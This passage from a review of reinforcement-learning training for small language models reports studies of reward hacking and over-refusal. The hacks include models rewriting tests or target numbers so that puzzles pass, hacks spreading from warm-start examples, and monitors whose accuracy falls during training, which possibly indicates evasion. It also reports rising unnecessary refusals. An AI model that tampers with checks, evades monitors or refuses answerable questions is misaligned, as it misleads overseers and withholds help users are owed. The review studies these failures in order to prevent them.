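| Correct answers, irrelevant documents added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Unnecessary refusals, supporting documents only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Unnecessary refusals, irrelevant documents added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

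The relevance term reduced unnecessary refusals by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the model still refused more than twice as often as before training when it had the evidence. On the training dataset, unnecessary refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% with supporting documents alone. The caution the model had learned carried over badly to StrategyQA, whose questions often depend on steps that the documents do not spell out. Unnecessary refusals there rose from 17% to 86% when irrelevant documents were added.

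Some of the gain in correct answers may come from better formatting, because the test counted only answers inside the right tags. Formatting is less likely to explain the difference between the two trained models, since both received the format reward.

Penalising unnecessary refusals, as the answer-aware rewards for image questions did, addresses the case in which the reward favours doing little, but it may not remove the incentive to refuse completely. If a model judges that there is a one-third chance that the evidence is missing, refusing is right a third of the time. Answering is right more often only if the model gets more than half of the answerable questions right. A weak model can still do better by refusing, so it may also need easier questions or more preparation.

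### Extra reward terms on school maths

Adding terms to a reward can also make training worse. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 school maths problems with three rewards, using five runs for each:

| Terms and weights | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 |
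| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, variety of wording 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, variety of wording 0.05, words that mark steps 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 |

A response in the wrong format scored zero under all three rewards. With the four-term reward, three of the five runs collapsed, and the models wrote long responses with no useful content.

The four-term reward still strongly favoured correct answers. According to its formula, a correct answer earned at least 0.93, while a wrong answer earned at most 0.09, even if it was long and never repeated itself. Training therefore did not find the policy that the reward favoured. The length term gave credit for useless text, but far too little to make empty responses the best policy.

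A likely reason that such a small term did so much damage is that GRPO's normalization can give a small bonus as much influence on the update as a full point for correctness. If all six responses in a group are wrong, their advantages come only from differences in length and wording. At a success rate of 20%, about a quarter of groups contain no correct answer. With the two-term reward, a group of correctly formatted wrong answers produces no update.

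This also explains why the format term did no lasting harm. Nearly every response soon had the right format, so format no longer distinguished one response from another. Length, by contrast, can vary in almost every group. A small reward term is therefore safer if the model can satisfy it completely and then gain nothing more from it.

The results do not show that the number of reward terms matters, although Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better. The five-term reward did better than the four-term one, and both of the weaker rewards included the length and wording terms. With the two-term reward, the model also learned useful behaviour without a specific reward for it, using words that mark steps, such as "first" and "next", in 65% of its responses.

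### Partial credit for code

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model little to learn from when it almost never passes. nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in OCaml, a programming language it knew poorly. Most programs failed before they reached the tests, so nonsense, an apology and a nearly correct program all earned 0. The project switched to a graded reward that gave separate credit for passing the type checker, compiling and passing tests.

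On about 1,000 test problems, the share of programs that compiled rose from roughly 20% to 70%. The number of correct solutions also rose, but by less. Many attempts that had failed to compile now compiled but failed the tests.

The graded reward allowed several shortcuts. In one run, the model filled its output with comment markers. In another, it produced repeated code blocks because a bug in the scorer gave badly formatted output partial credit for work the model had not done. nilenso added penalties for such outputs. The model also often settled for a reliable middling reward instead of attempting a full solution.

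If partial credit is too generous, a model can earn more reward by settling for it than by attempting a full solution. Suppose a cautious program compiles 95% of the time but never passes the tests, while a serious attempt passes 10% of the time and compiles without passing another 40%. If compiling earns 0.3 and passing earns 1, the cautious program averages 0.285 and the serious attempt 0.22. If compiling earns only 0.1, the averages are 0.095 and 0.14, so the serious attempt earns more.

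The OCaml project did not run a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward. In another small trial, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), only the model trained with partial credit passed any tests. This is very weak evidence, because that model succeeded on just one of 20 prompts and its training had continued from an earlier trained model.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested partial credit more carefully on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They compared a reward for passing every test with one equal to the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but made little difference by the end:

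| Model, trained with GRPO | Solved in one attempt: pass or fail | Solved in one attempt: share of tests | Solved within 16 attempts: pass or fail | Solved within 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the first of these models, the two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, so partial credit did not let the model solve many more problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score itself, because a crude program can pass many tests while a nearly correct one with a single mistake may pass few. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates can also conflict and largely cancel out. *Beyond Binary* (2026) similarly found that the raw share of tests passed, used alone as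 the reward, did worse than an outcome reward, especially on harder benchmarks.

The OCaml result is compatible with these comparisons because the models started with different abilities. Partial credit can teach a skill that a full solution needs, such as writing code that compiles, when successes are too rare for pass-or-fail training to reinforce. It helps less when most groups already contain a success.

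Partial credit therefore addresses a low success rate at the start of training, which can cause training to miss a policy that the reward favours. A developer can use it until full successes become common and then switch to pass-or-fail rewards. Li and colleagues tried this, switching after 256 of 768 steps. The model solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt, the same as with pass-or-fail rewards throughout, so the switch neither helped nor harmed a model that could already learn from its successes.

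## Trials of remedies that change the model, the data or the update

A developer can also keep the reward as it is and raise the model's success rate before reinforcement learning begins. One way is to use a larger model, as the kernel-writing project did. Another is to improve the prompt or provide a set of worked examples, which takes far fewer resources.

### Raising the success rate first

Tattersall (2026), in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to multiply numbers of two to five digits. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. At first the model often left its reasoning section blank and got all but the simplest problems wrong. Tattersall added one worked example to the prompt, which split 12 × 2 into 10 × 2 + 2 × 2, instead of using a supervised warm start. With this prompt, the untrained model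 solved 89% of problems with two two-digit numbers and 30% of those with three-digit numbers, so GRPO had some correct answers to reinforce.

Each version in the table had one 24-hour run on a single graphics processor. The columns give accuracy on 100 test problems of each size, and the last size never appeared in training:

| Version | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 6 × 3 digits |
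|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GRPO | 91% | 72% | 24% | 64% |
| GRPO without the KL term on uniform groups | 96% | 89% | 60% | 78% |
| DAPO | 93% | 81% | 50% | 66% |
| No KL term on uniform groups, adaptive choice of problems | 94% | 92% | 69% | 80% |

The model went from 0% to 92% correct on four-digit problems, so a lack of capacity did not cause the initial failure. It could practise the steps on easier problems, and after training it no longer needed the worked example. Tattersall recommends a supervised warm start for models that can't reach any initial success through prompting.

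In the plain GRPO run, 58.7% of prompts produced a uniform group, with all eight answers right or all eight wrong. For such a group, only the KL term affects the update, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. More than halfway through this run, accuracy on the three hardest problem sizes fell to zero before recovering. Tattersall suspects that a series of uniform groups partly caused the crash. Dropping the KL term for uniform groups raised five-digit accuracy from 24% to 60%, and no similar crash occurred.

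This change also removed more than half of the KL term's total weight. A lower β on every prompt, about 0.004 instead of 0.01, might have worked equally well, but Tattersall did not test this. The DAPO run dropped the KL term and also beat plain GRPO, but it also changed the batches, the clipping rule and the reward.

Dropping the KL term on uniform groups could be harmful if a model starts refusing everything. Every group would then be uniform, so the rule would remove the only force, though a weak one, that could still pull the model back.

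The adaptive version chose problem sizes that the model solved about half of the time. It scored each group by

1 − |2n/8 − 1|

where n is the number of correct answers out of eight. The score is 1 when four answers are correct and 0 when none or all are. Sizes with high recent scores appeared more often, but each of the 16 combinations of digits kept at least a 2% chance of selection. The gain on five-digit problems, from 60% to 69%, could be chance, since each version had one run and 100 test problems of that size.

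### Hacks hidden in a warm start

Supervised examples can also teach a model to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, models answered the Countdown number puzzle with two files, the solution and the test that checked it. A model could rewrite the test or change the target number to pass without solving the puzzle.

The researchers generated about 16,000 worked examples with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini found no solution, it sometimes rewrote the test, so some of its hacks passed too. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190.

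After the warm start, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model had learned to hack when the researchers applied the same reward without a warm start.

Among the other models, the hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers then trained three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. All three learned to hack during reinforcement learning, generally sooner when the share of hacks was larger. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% even with the 5% set. That set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the 190 in the original data, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

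The loophole in these examples was also present during reinforcement learning. Hacking may spread less easily to new loopholes. EleutherAI found that Qwen models trained on one set of exploits used new exploits much more often only when the prompt asked them to hack.

Removing the hacked examples before the warm start worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other remedy. This remedy requires a reliable check of every example, but only once.

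Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept hacking below 20% while the model continued to improve. A correct solution earned 1, a failed attempt 0 and a detected hack 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Honest attempts therefore earned more on average than detected hacks only if their success rate exceeded 1 − p, or 75% at the smallest penalty and 25% at the largest. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, as this calculation would suggest.

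Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced hacking faster, but it damaged performance. With the stricter wording, the share of puzzles solved fell to zero. A model that has stopped solving the task can also have a low hacking rate, so a low rate is not enough to show that a remedy works.

Warm starts can spread refusals in a similar way, as they did in the maths experiment by Jha and colleagues. Developers should therefore check worked examples for needless refusals and empty reasoning as well as hacks.

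### The order of the problems

Developers often start small models on easy problems because hard ones produce few successes to reinforce. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tested this approach by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by writing its own tests. When they ordered the problems from easiest to hardest, based on how often the model solved them before training, hacking took over earlier than with many other orders.

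They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with hacks. GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when the other responses in its group fail, which supports this explanation.

The researchers then used their simulator to pick four promising orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real training runs, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones (random, easiest first, most hackable first and least hackable first). The share of correct solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

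These orders delay hacking but do not prevent it, so a developer still has to stop training in time. The simulator also took less compute than testing more than a few orders directly on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its ten reference runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49.

Small models still need problems they can sometimes solve. Tattersall's adaptive version moved from easy multiplication to hard and had the highest accuracy on the hardest problems, but it checked answers exactly, so there was no loophole to exploit. Starting with easy problems therefore seems reasonable when the scorer is reliable. If the scorer may have loopholes, a developer could keep some easy problems throughout training so that the model can still earn reward for correct solutions and not only for hacks, though neither study tested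 this.

The order of the questions could also affect refusal under a penalty rule. If the hard questions all come late, answering may lose reward on average during that part of training, which is one of the conditions for collapse. A model that learned to answer easy questions early could still learn to refuse later.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared remedies for the same test-writing loophole in Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without a remedy, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79% of test responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still wrote its own tests.

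They tested three remedies:

- A penalty reduces the reward of outputs that a monitor flags as hacks.
- Screening leaves flagged outputs out of the update.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The developer removes this instruction afterwards, in the hope that the model will hack only when it is present.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Both also produced more correct solutions than training in an environment without the loophole, though the researchers could not establish why.

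Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. With a penalty and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15% across three runs because one of them learned to hack. No run hacked when the penalty was combined with a linear probe, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate. The probe may have detected signs that come before a hack, but the researchers did not confirm this.

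Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate monitor. During training, its accuracy at identifying hacks fell to about 50%, although it caught 85 to 95% of them. A penalty based on its judgments still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. Both the penalty and screening also reduced how much the model learned about programming.

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40 to 60%, so an average over three seeds may not describe any of them well. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening harmed performance slightly less than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy.

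The researchers traced one failed penalty run to the size of its penalty. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points and a failed but correctly formatted solution earned 0.5. The penalty subtracted 3 points from a detected hack, so with a 90% detection rate a hack earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure. In general, if the monitor detects a fraction r of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 3/r to make hacking pay less than failing. That is 3.3 points at a 90% detection rate and 6 points at 50%.

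A large penalty can push the model toward trivial programs if the monitor also flags honest attempts. Suppose the penalty is 4 points and an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, roughly the untrained model's rate on the training problems. Before penalties, an honest attempt then earns an average of 0.6 points more than a trivial program. If the monitor wrongly flags more than 15% of honest attempts and never flags the trivial program, the trivial program earns more on average. The benchmark's reported results do not include this outcome, but developers should check for it when they raise a penalty.

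The model may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs that ended with hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the language-model judge was unreliable. Too few runs ended with hacking to show that evasion caused the drop.

Inoculation prompting had very uneven results. Once the instruction was gone, the model hacked little in some runs and almost every time in others. The prompt that reduced hacking most also harmed performance most. The method worked better in *Countdown-Code*, where it almost eliminated hacking in two models after the instruction was removed.

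*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop version of the benchmark, added medical conversations in which part of the reward favoured flattery. Its best remedies matched the performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. It identified imperfect monitors and variation between runs as the main difficulties.

### Restricting the direction of the update

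Other remedies do not need to detect hacks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restricted the directions in which training could change the model. They first measured how each weight matrix had changed since the start of training and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of that change. In a run without hacking, the main direction at step 20 and the one at step 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run where the model learned to hack, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

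Their method begins with a few supervised steps on clean data. The K largest directions of the resulting change form a trusted subspace. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient G with

U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the only trusted direction is (1, 0), the model updates with (3, 0).

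The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with maths problems that contained a loophole. They measured the true reward on problems without it:

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
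| Projection, one direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. Like the gradient penalty, it only delayed the collapse, while projection kept the true reward above 0.5.

The main benefit was stability. Ordinary training also reached 0.505 before hacking took over, so a developer who could measure the true reward and stop in time would have obtained almost as good a model. Using fewer trusted directions delayed hacking for longer but restricted the model's learning more.

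It is not yet clear that the choice of directions produced the benefit. The weights in Λ add up to 1, so using several directions also shrinks the gradient, which could slow both learning and hacking. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would test whether the choice matters.

### Regularizing only the default prompt

An ordinary KL anchor compares the model with its starting version on the prompts used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, instead apply the comparison when the model has no system prompt, the opening instruction that tells a model how to behave. The reward applies only under a training prompt, which in their main experiment describes the model as an expert Python programmer. Their objective is to minimize

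RL loss under the training prompt + w × KL divergence under the default prompt

They propose that a model's default behaviour influences how it acts under other prompts. Keeping the default behaviour close to its starting point should therefore make it harder for a new hack to spread, while leaving the model freer to improve under the training prompt.

They trained Qwen3-4B on the test-writing loophole and evaluated it under four system prompts, one of which told the model not to hack:

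| Method | Accuracy under the training prompt | Average accuracy under four prompts | Hacking rate, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| KL anchor, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Default-prompt regularization, w = 0.05 | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The KL anchor and the new regularizer both stopped the hack, but only the new regularizer kept the gain in accuracy. With plain GRPO, the model hacked 54% of the time even when instructed not to in the prompt. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between seeds, so the size of the new regularizer's accuracy advantage over the KL anchor is uncertain. The new regularizer reduced hacking by much more than that variation, and a weight of only 0.01 kept hacking at or below 0.7% under the same four prompts.

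The regularizer would probably not repair a warm start contaminated with examples of hacks. Zhao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B supervised training on such examples. Regularization cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt the model still hacked 74% of the time. They suggest that a model learns a hack directly from examples, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced it.

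### What KL anchors prevent

KL anchors had very different effects across these experiments:

| Training task | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with a loophole | 0.001 | Hacking took over within about 50 steps |
| Multiplication | 0.01 | Accuracy rose, but removing the term from uniform groups improved it further |
| Legal questions with a reward for style and length | 0.02 | Accuracy still fell from 50% to 7.2% |
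| Programming with a test-writing loophole | 0.05 | No hacking, but most of the accuracy gain was lost |

These rows show that a weak penalty can fail to stop a hack and a stronger one can prevent useful learning, because the penalty depends on how far the policy moves, not on whether the change is good. They do not identify a safe value of β, since the tasks and models differ.

The anchor also restrains rare behaviours more than common ones. If the starting model produces a behaviour with probability π, always producing it requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/π). This minimum is about 7.0 for the test-writing hack, which began at 0.09%, but only 2.1 for refusing every question if the model initially refuses 12% of them. An anchor that prevents an unusual exploit may therefore still allow a model to refuse everything, and its pull towards the starting model weakens as the model answers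 fewer questions.

Default-prompt regularization may have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning, it compares the models on outputs from the current policy, which no longer contain answers if the model stops answering under the default prompt. The supervised version uses the starting model's outputs instead. According to the analysis by Che and colleagues, this form of KL penalty would keep pulling the model back towards answering.

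The researchers tested prompt ordering, monitor-based penalties, screening, inoculation prompting, gradient projection and default-prompt regularization only on rewards that a model could exploit. They did not test whether any of these remedies prevents a model from refusing everything or giving minimal answers. The result for gradient projection could depend on the clean data, because refusals in that data might make refusal one of the trusted directions.
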